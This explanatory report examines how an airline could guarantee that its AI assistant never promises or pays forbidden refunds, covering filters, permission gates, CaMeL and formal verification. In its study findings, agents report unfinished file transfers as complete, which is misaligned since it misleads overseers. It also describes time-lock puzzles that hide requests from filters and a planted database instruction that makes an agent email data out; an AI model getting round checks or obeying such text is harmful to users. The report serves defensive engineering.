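The airline's 137 failures are the ones that tuning didn't prevent. A tester who writes 1,000 blatant false promises will mostly produce the kind that the tuned assistant no longer makes, and a 95% catch rate on those may not indicate how well the filter catches the rest. Karne also found a partial remedy. Training one filter on several wordings of the same requests, along with harmless counterparts, raised its catch rate from 24% to 89% on requests the model answered. An airline could do the same with false promises from its logs.

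### A filter that knows the fare rules

Most commercial filters screen for violence, hate and similar harms. Hoover and colleagues give the refund in the Air Canada case as an example of a loss outside those categories. They built a test of 543 conversations with business rules such as "Do not give discounts". They scored filters by F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct; a perfect filter scores 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1%, even with the rules written into its instructions. Their own filter, trained on 40,000 made-up company policies, scored 73.1%.

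Newer models read a policy better, but they still make many mistakes when rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten leading models and several filters could identify which rules a chatbot had broken in 1,000 conversations, each with a written policy. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a filter designed to take a custom policy, fell from 38.6% to 2.0%.

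These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A typical conversation broke about six rules, and an error on any rule counted as failure, whereas the airline wants the answer to one question. Still, when a phrase resembled an exception, models would apply the exception without checking the rest of the conversation. They also flagged statements that the chatbot had only quoted or denied, which in the airline's case could mean blocking "You are not entitled to a refund".

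Refund policies consist largely of exceptions, so this is a serious weakness. Asking about one rule at a time, with its exceptions listed next to it, raised gpt-oss-safeguard's figure from 2.0% to 42.3%. This takes more computation because the filter has to read each conversation once per rule, but that would probably be manageable for an airline that only screens replies about refunds.

### Do layers multiply?

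A second filter reduces the number of false promises that get through only if it catches some that the first one missed. Suppose each filter misses 5% of false promises. If the second is as good at catching what the first missed as it is at catching false promises in general, then 137 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.34, get through each month, which is about one every three months. If it misses exactly the same replies as the first, 7 a month still get through. The second filter could also nearly double the number of wrong blocks, to 10,000.

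In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested how often AI systems fail together. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary software scored both against fixed rules. In 6,000 of the missions, both agents were copies of the same model, Mistral Small 24B. The first failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. Both actually failed on 36.3%, which is 90% of the missions on which either failed.

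When the first agent failed, the second also failed 92% of the time, which is the important figure for a checker. A filter whose errors overlapped this much with the assistant's would let through about 126 of the 137 false promises, compared with 51 if it had the same overall failure rate but its errors were independent.

Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between the two agents' failures. With copies of one model, the odds of the second agent failing were nearly 800 times higher when the first had failed. With a different model, they were a little over 100 times higher, and whether that model came from the same vendor made no consistent difference. But a weaker link doesn't necessarily make the second agent a better checker. A model of similar ability from another vendor failed in 87% of the cases where the first agent had, which would let through 120 false promises.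 A weaker model from the same vendor failed about half of all missions overall, so it failed in 97% of those cases and would let through 133 false promises.

The experiment tested agents handing off work rather than filters, so these numbers don't predict the airline's results. Bad work from the first agent can make the second more likely to fail, although failures also clustered in two other set-ups where the agents worked separately. The missions were also hard enough that both agents failed more than a third of the time, and checking a finished reply is often easier than writing one. But assuming that failures are independent without testing it would be just as wrong as applying these numbers to the airline.

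Research on models as judges suggests the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the overlap grows as models become more capable. Even using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specially for making decisions, and found that the two kinds erred on so many of the same items that using one to back up the other gained little.

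Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of actual filters missed harmful requests together more often than they would if their misses were independent. Blocking whatever either filter in a pair flagged never beat the best single filter when both approaches were held to the same 1% false-alarm rate.

Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining filters that use different information. One is a probe that uses the numbers Claude computes internally, and the other uses the text. Their scores for how dangerous attacks were matched less closely than the scores of two text filters did, and averaging them stopped more attacks than either filter did alone. An airline that rents its model probably can't install a probe, but it can give its filter information the assistant didn't use, such as the passenger's booking and the exact fare rule. Checking answers with formal logic is a more ambitious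 version of the same idea.

The safest approach for a contract is to test the assistant and its filters as one system and count the false promises that come out. This requires the large samples that testing the filter separately seemed to avoid. For systems with several parts, Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to measure how often the parts succeed together, in pairs and in threes, and calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. In one trial, four agents all succeeded on 53% of 717 missions. The method could certify a rate of only 41%, but that figure doesn't depend on any assumption about how the agents' failures are related.

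### Can any filter catch everything?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient input filter can work. Their proof relies on cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed number of steps to solve, even with more computers. In the standard example, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes knows a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that nobody else has one but haven't proved it, so the theorem is conditional on that assumption.

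Roughly, the argument is that an attacker can lock a forbidden request inside a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking message. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request. The filter doesn't, because it has to be much faster than the model or it would take too much computing to run on every message. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the message from a harmless one. It could block both, but that would also block ordinary users.

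The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that Claude or GPT is one. Ball and colleagues build a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. Their warning is fair for anyone guarding against determined and well-funded attackers, but passengers asking about a cancelled flight are unlikely to be such attackers.

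A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that nobody can recognise from the text without solving a puzzle, such as a business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A false refund promise is a little harder to catch, because the filter has to get the fare rules right, but the promise isn't hidden. It can only mislead a passenger who can read it, and an output filter can read it too. So even if a passenger got a puzzle past the input filter, the assistant would still have to state the promise in plain words.

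## Rules enforced by ordinary software around the model

A filter that classifies text by its meaning will sometimes make mistakes. But ordinary software can enforce an exactly defined rule, such as a required reply format or a payment limit, whatever the model writes, which makes a hard guarantee possible.

### Forcing replies into a fixed format

Tuning can only make a token rare, while constrained decoding can set its probability to zero. The developer supplies a schema, an exact description of the allowed format. Before picking each token, the software excludes every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

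OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises replies that always fit the developer's schema, including any list of allowed values, although the model can still refuse on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* makes a similar promise for Claude's replies and for its tool calls, which are requests to other software.

The airline could require every refund answer to include a field containing either "refundable" or "not refundable". The software can guarantee that the field contains one of these two values, but not that the model picks the right one. According to the software blog tianpan.co (2026), confusing correct structure with correct content is one of the most expensive mistakes in putting AI into production.

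Forcing the model to choose from a fixed set of answers can make a false answer more likely. Suppose the model would start with "It depends" 90% of the time, "not refundable" 8% and "refundable", which is false, 2%. If the schema allows only the last two, rescaling their probabilities to total 100% raises the chance of "refundable" from 2% to 20%. Adding a third value, such as "ask a member of staff", would probably prevent most of this increase.

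### A gate in front of the refund system

A language model can't pay anyone by itself. It writes a request, and other software carries it out. Before that happens, a permission gate checks the request against fixed rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or make the model re-examine its plan. The last option leaves the decision to the model, so it can't support a hard guarantee.

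A simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions without the rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But Wang and colleagues had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the robot result mainly shows that software applies a suitable rule reliably. Finding suitable rules is harder. Human-written rules prevented a car from breaking the law in all eight driving scenarios, while rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did so in five.

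AWS sells a gate of this kind called AgentCore Policy, whose general availability it announced in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The gate checks every tool call that passes through a gateway outside the agent's own code. Customers write "permit" and "forbid" rules in a language called Cedar. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gate refuses any request that no rule permits, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule.

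The airline's gate might permit a refund only if all of these hold:

- The booking belongs to the passenger who is signed in.
- The fare is refundable, the airline cancelled the flight, or the passenger bought the ticket in the past 24 hours.
- The amount is no more than the passenger paid, minus any earlier refunds.

Suppose the ill passenger persuades the assistant to request a $400 refund for her non-refundable ticket. The gate looks up the booking and finds that the flight is operating and that she bought the ticket three weeks ago. No rule permits the refund, so the airline doesn't pay. The outcome is the same whether the assistant makes 137 such requests a month or 137,000.

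The gate can enforce a rule reliably only if the data it checks is reliable. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule against refunds more than 90 days after an order, but the rule takes the order date from the model's own request, so a model that gave the wrong date could get around it. According to the same article, a model writes the inputs to a tool call but can't alter identity data from the customer's login. The airline's gate should therefore accept only the booking reference and the amount from the model, and look up the rest in the airline's records.

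The rules can also be wrong. *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts under $500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That error costs the company nothing, but with the opposite error the company would pay every refund the rule wrongly allowed. AWS can analyse Cedar rules mathematically for contradictions, but this analysis can't show which limit the company intended.

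A refund can also be a mistake even if it complies with the fare rules. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, point out that a refund within an agent's authorised limit may need a manager's approval or the customer's consent. For example, if a passenger only asks how much she would get back, the model might cancel her flight. The airline could have its software block the refund until she presses a confirmation button, which the model cannot press.

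### Rules about what happened earlier

AgentCore Policy uses a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on earlier events. One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour, which stops it from paying an account number it made up. Another caps the total an agent can transfer in a session. AWS warns that a caller who controls the session's ID can reset such a cap by starting a new session, so the airline should enforce its daily refund limit in its own ledger.

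InfoQ (2026) notes that agents make several calls at once, so a rule that works when calls arrive in sequence can fail when they overlap. Two $400 refunds for the same ticket might both pass if the gate checks each before it has recorded the other. Cedar's automated analysis also doesn't work on rules about earlier events.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces a more formal system called ContrAgent. Each rule combines an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide with a guarantee of what the agent will do if they provide it. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. Anyone reading the log can then tell whether the agent broke its guarantee or the policy service supplied bad data, which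 is useful if a vendor runs one and the airline runs the other.

Xiao and colleagues write the rules in a logic of sequences. Their example of a guarantee, slightly simplified, is

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

In the formula, U means "until" and G means "always", so the agent may not issue a refund until it has approval, and no refund may exceed $42. ContrAgent turns the formula into a checker that updates after every call. If the agent has approval but requests a $50 refund, no later action could satisfy the formula, so the software blocks the call and reports the broken rule to the agent.

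Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some tasks were permitted under the company's written procedure and others were forbidden:

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the model's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
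| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is useful for a contract because the vendor could replace the model without weakening the protection, although the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks.

The rules still have to cover everything that matters. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure, ContrAgent caught only about 75% of them. They attribute the misses to gaps in the rules, because the figure would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points if ContrAgent had read the key events perfectly.

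ContrAgent can also grade finished conversations. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of safe and unsafe behaviour, it had an F1 score of 91.8%, against 74.4% for GPT-4o. On τ²-bench, it checked 37 policy rules, and Claude 3.7, an older model, broke at least one in nearly every successful run. The most common violation was a minor one, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Depending on the field, the model completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts without breaking any other rule.

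The fourth test replayed attacks that hid instructions in the material an agent read. ContrAgent cut their average success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% using rules written without knowledge of the attacks. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only changed what the agent wrote in its reply, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

### Keeping outside text from steering the assistant

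Hiding instructions in an email, web page or document is called indirect prompt injection. A travel agency's email about a booking might contain a hidden line telling the airline's assistant to cancel the return flight and refund it to another card. If the fare is refundable, the gate described above would allow the refund.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, prevents hidden instructions from adding actions to the assistant's plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

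1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a flight number.
3. Software runs the program, keeps track of which values came from outside text, and checks them against security rules before each call.

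The hidden line in the email therefore can't add a cancellation to a program that doesn't contain one. It can still affect which existing branch runs, or supply a false card number for a refund the passenger requested. The airline would need a security rule for that, such as allowing refunds only to the card used for payment. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a passenger who insists on a nonexistent right to a refund.

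This protection makes agents less useful, partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave teams of agents 112 multi-step professional tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share they completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the less restrictive SecureClaw. That test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have lowered its score. Some of the loss is intentional. The programmer Simon Willison quotes researchers who say such designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

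The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

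The proposed remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, which lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. In 949 attempts per model, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the remedy. If the airline's assistant passes refunds to a separate payments agent, the vendor therefore has to guarantee the whole system, not just each agent.

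### Checking that the task was done

A gate can stop the assistant from taking an action, but it can't make the assistant take one. If a rule says the assistant must eventually send a confirmation after every refund, a missing confirmation breaks the rule only when the conversation ends. The airline's assistant might tell a passenger that her refund has gone through when the payment has failed.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) studied this problem on a working data service with several storage sites. They asked agents to copy a file to a particular site and confirm that it had arrived, with a deadline of 30 seconds. Seven models made eight attempts each. In 23 of these 56 ordinary tasks, the file hadn't fully arrived by the deadline, but the agents reported 21 of the 23 as done.

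In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting. Some agents saw an empty destination and reported success anyway. Others took acceptance of the transfer request as proof that the file had arrived, or read the size of the whole folder instead of the file's.

Orzechowski and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a task was done:

| Evidence of completion | Late or failed tasks accepted (of 23) | Successful tasks not accepted (of 33) |
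|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 |
| No errors from the service | 14 | 1 |
| A language model reads the agent's log | 0 | 20 |
| One check of the file when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

A single check did well here but accepted 9 of 16 failures on a second task, deleting a file from every site. Deletions take time to spread, so checking only once can give the wrong answer.

They then took the decision away from the agent. Before each task, an operator sets a completion contract, which states the required result, the deadline, who is responsible and what to do after a failure. A separate program checks the service every three seconds and releases the agent's report only if it detected the required result by the deadline. Otherwise, the program waits longer or tells the agent to try again, and the missed deadline stays on record.

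With this check in place, all 56 ordinary copying tasks ended in a verified completion, though 29 needed more time or another attempt. When the team added a 35-second delay to the transfers, every first attempt missed the deadline. The system eventually verified 53 of the 56 and marked the other three as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109 completions it accepted, which puts the rate of false completions below 3.4% with 95% confidence. The check raised the cost of running two Claude models by 5% to 17%.

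The check made the agents' reports reliable, but it didn't ensure that they finished their work on time. It also guaranteed only the result stated in the contract. The copying contract compared file sizes, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. Before the airline's program tells a passenger that a refund is on its way, it should confirm that the payment ledger shows the right amount going to the right card.

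### What the airline can rule out

The airline can make the forbidden payment impossible if the gate's rules match the refund policy, the booking data is correct, and every way of making the payment goes through the gate. The last condition is easy to overlook. In the study by Orzechowski and colleagues, agents tried 117 calls to tools outside the set for their task, and the software blocked all of them. Of those calls, 64 were to an operation that offered another way to place the file. If an airline guards its refund tool but lets the assistant issue travel vouchers freely, the assistant may still give the customer the forbidden payment as a voucher.

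These are familiar conditions for business software, and engineers can test each one without knowing how the model works. A vendor could reasonably promise that the assistant will never pay a refund the gate's rules forbid, provided the airline takes responsibility for its fare data.

A gate on tool calls can't block the forbidden sentence, "You are entitled to a full refund", because the assistant can write it without calling a tool. The sentence can do harm as soon as the passenger reads it. To rule it out, the airline has to stop the assistant from writing its own replies.

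An airline could write 200 approved replies for its chatbot and use constrained decoding to make the model return only the number of one of them. Ordinary software would then show the passenger the matching text, so the passenger could see only replies the airline had approved, however the model behaves.

An approved sentence such as "Your ticket is refundable" can still be false for a particular passenger, so the software should show it only when the booking record supports it. Each reply also has to make sense by itself. A bare "Yes" would be a false promise in answer to some questions, and "Flexible fares are refundable" could mislead a passenger who doesn't know which fare she has. With these precautions, the model might still choose an irrelevant reply, but it couldn't promise a refund that the fare rules don't allow.

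Fixed replies give up much of what makes a language model useful. They can't combine the answers to two questions, explain a rule in terms of the passenger's own trip, or deal with a situation nobody anticipated. AWS argues that using hard-coded workflows alone defeats the purpose of putting a language model in charge, because the result is a traditional application with a language model as its interface. It still considers them useful for well-understood tasks, which probably include much refund advice.

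The cost also depends on how many conversations the limit covers. Suppose approved replies can handle 80% of conversations, and staff spend five minutes on each of the rest. If the limit applies only to the 50,000 monthly conversations about refunds, staff must handle 10,000 a month, which takes about 833 hours, or five full-time staff. If it applies to all 1,000,000 monthly conversations, staff must handle 200,000, which takes about 100 full-time staff.

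Restricting the assistant to approved text only in refund conversations isn't a hard guarantee, because something has to decide which conversations are about refunds. If a classifier decides, it will miss some, and the free-form replies in those conversations could promise a refund. The airline could reduce this risk by sending passengers to a separate refund page that uses only approved text, and filtering replies everywhere else. It could then guarantee that the refund page will never make an unapproved promise, but could offer only a measured failure rate for the rest of the assistant.

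## What formal verification can prove about a language model

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely written specification. Engineers can test the airline's permission gate on thousands of bookings, but a proof would cover every possible booking. A vendor with such a proof for the assistant's replies would have grounds to promise that they would never violate the specification. Researchers can already prove some properties of neural networks, which include language models, but the networks are mostly small and the properties are much simpler than telling the truth about refunds.

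A proof needs an exact description of the system, a specification of correct behavior, and a complete argument that the system meets the specification. For the gate, the description is its code, and the specification might be "total refunds never exceed what the passenger paid". A language model also has an exact description, since the vendor knows every number in the network, but the specification and the argument are much harder to supply.

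### Proving that a small change doesn't flip the answer

Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Take a tiny classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that flags a message when its score s is above zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

s = 2h₁ − h₂

Here h₁ and h₂ are the network's neurons, and replacing negative numbers with zero is an operation called ReLU. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, both neurons equal 1 and the score is 1, so the classifier flags the message. Would it still do so if each input changed by up to 0.1? Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many points to try. Interval bound propagation instead carries the whole range through the network, one step at a time:

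| Quantity | Inputs change by up to 0.1 | Inputs change by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| x₂ | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| s | 0.4 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.4, which proves that the answer never flips. For changes of up to 0.2, the answer still never flips, but the method can't prove it because its lower bound is negative. Both neurons stay positive throughout that range, so the score is x₁ − 3x₂, and its lowest value is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The method's bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both.

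A method is sound if it never proves anything false, and complete if it can also settle every case. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. When they fail to prove a true claim, splitting the input range into smaller pieces often makes the proof succeed. In our example, if we cut the square of possible inputs into 16 smaller squares and bound each one separately, the lowest bound on the score rises to 0.1, which is enough for the proof. But cutting each range into four pieces gives 16 boxes for two inputs and about 10^18 for 30 inputs. The best tools therefore choose carefully where to split, and track how different neurons depend on the same inputs.

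### How large a network can the tools handle?

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble as networks grow. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced an early verification tool in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, every clause requires at least one of three yes-or-no conditions to hold. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the expression

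1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network can add up these expressions, and its output reaches the maximum only if the puzzle has a solution. So a method that quickly verified every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no method can. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this result as the reason why tools for large networks usually settle for being sound but incomplete.

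NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problems tested in practice have often been easier. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The tool took days to answer some questions and never finished others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools now answer all 186 ACAS Xu questions, within about two minutes per question. Four tools also solved all 100 problems that used networks built from 3-SAT puzzles.

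These are some of the results of the overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

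The transformer row is the most relevant, because language models are transformers. The filter gpt-oss-safeguard-120B has about 120 billion parameters, more than 1.5 million times as many as the larger of the two networks in that task. The VGGNet16 result is impressive, but that network has a simpler design, and some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. One other tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this may overstate its ability. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the task, had removed most questions with a known counterexample, so the task may not reveal when a tool reports incorrect proofs.

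Memory also limits formal verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit all their calculations on one graphics processor. The paper adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several processors.

The largest language models in recent work of this kind are still tiny by commercial standards. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used eight-token inputs and slightly shifted the numbers that represent each token. The shifts, of 0.001 to 0.002, cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing one word with another. Part of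 the error estimate comes from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, rather than from a proof. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

A tool's result can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, although the winner did so only once in the main track. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, while real networks compute with rounded ones, so a result may not hold for the real network in cases very close to a boundary. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that other software can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

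### A formula for "misleading"

Even if faster computers solved the problem of scale, the airline would still have to specify exactly which replies are forbidden. A ban on the words "full refund" is exact, but it would block "You are not entitled to a full refund" and allow "You'll get all your money back". A ban on misleading replies is closer to what the airline wants, but nobody has a formula for it.

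The competition's sentence task shows the usual workaround, which is to represent sentences with the same meaning as a geometric region. Its designers were concerned with European rules that require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and with chatbots giving harmful medical advice. They collected sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated rewordings of each. They used an existing language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group of rewordings. The tools had to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

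Each proof covers only a box of numbers, so it may miss a rewording that nobody generated, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produces the numbers is much larger than the classifier and isn't part of the proof. Even a perfect score on this task therefore wouldn't prove that a chatbot recognises every way of asking whether it is human, let alone that it answers truthfully.

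Whether a reply is misleading also depends on the reader. Suppose the assistant tells a passenger, "Most people who ask us for a refund after a cancellation get one." This could be true because the airline itself cancelled most of those flights. A passenger who cancelled her own trip might still conclude that she will get a refund. To prove that no reply leaves a passenger with a false belief, the vendor would need a mathematical model of what passengers know and how they read, and the proof would hold only for the passengers in that model.

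The airline could avoid modelling its passengers by forbidding only statements that contradict the booking record. That specification would be much easier to write, but the sentence about "most people" would comply with it. Like the permission gate, the proof would depend on accurate booking data.

### Do undecidability results rule out a proof?

Some sceptics argue that safety is impossible to prove even in principle, often citing Rice's theorem from 1953. By this theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

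The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program, or from designing a program so that the proof is easy. A verifier also doesn't have to decide every case. If it can't prove that an action is safe, the deployer can refuse to run that action. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is also often cited in these arguments, has a similar limit. It shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, but gives no reason to think that a particular fact about airline refunds is unprovable.

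Rice's theorem also relies on programs that can run forever. The airline's assistant has fixed parameters, a maximum conversation length and a maximum reply length, so it always stops, and it can receive only a finite number of different conversations. In principle, a computer could list them all and check every possible reply against any rule that software can apply. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible messages of 1,000 tokens, so no computer will finish. An agent with unlimited steps and storage is closer to the programs the theorem covers, but a deployer can cap both. The obstacle to verifying a bounded assistant is therefore the amount of computation, which better methods can reduce.

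### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for basing AI safety on proofs. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of guaranteeing that harm never happens.

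Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet high safety standards, so the standards for AI should be at least as strict. They want developers to have to demonstrate that a system is safe once it passes some level of risk or capability. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this with drug approval and proposes banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds. In a toy example from the talk, software analysed a network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that does the same job, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those not in the network's training data. A company could then run the program instead of the network.

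Andrew Dickson's reply, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, focuses on the world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, adds that guarantees about biology would require something like a thousand more years of progress. Its speaker welcomes the use of AI to build verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Companies that used only verified tools would lose out to competitors using general-purpose AI.

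In a comment on Dickson's post, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro accepted most of its specific points but drew a different conclusion. Omohundro expects AI systems to become much more mathematically sophisticated, and attackers much more powerful, over the next decade. If so, the slow past adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to how useful they will be.

Better mathematical ability helps with writing proofs and may help with building world models, but it doesn't supply missing measurements. Dickson's objection therefore still seems strong for questions like whether an AI-designed molecule is harmless. It is much weaker for the airline's payments, where the relevant world consists of bookings, fare rules and a ledger, all already in a computer. Refund advice falls in between because the fare rules are easy to model but the passengers are not.

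### Shorter proofs through understanding

Researchers can also try to prove how often a model is right, which is closer to the airline's draft clause than robustness is. If a small network has to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so a useful proof has to be much shorter than the list of inputs.

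In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list do it. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, a verifier program takes the network's parameters and an explanation of how it works, and returns the worst accuracy consistent with both. If the explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it, the verifier only has to bound how far the parameters deviate from that pattern.

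Better explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. But real networks contain small deviations with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up from step to step even if the deviations mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues name this as a key obstacle and suggest that future work might accept guarantees about typical cases instead, which would be a weaker basis for a promise. Even a full proof of accuracy would apply only to a stated prompt distribution.

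### Certificates for a single prompt or a sample of prompts

Some tools certify how likely a language model is to follow a rule without proving anything about its inner workings. *BEAVER* (2025) does this for one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible replies, using the exact probability that the model gives to each next token, and software checks the finished replies against the rule. Suppose that for one refund question, the correct replies found so far account for 97% of the probability, false promises for 0.1%, and unfinished replies for 2.9%. The chance of a correct reply is then between 97% and 99.9%. Further steps can only narrow this range, which has no sampling error.

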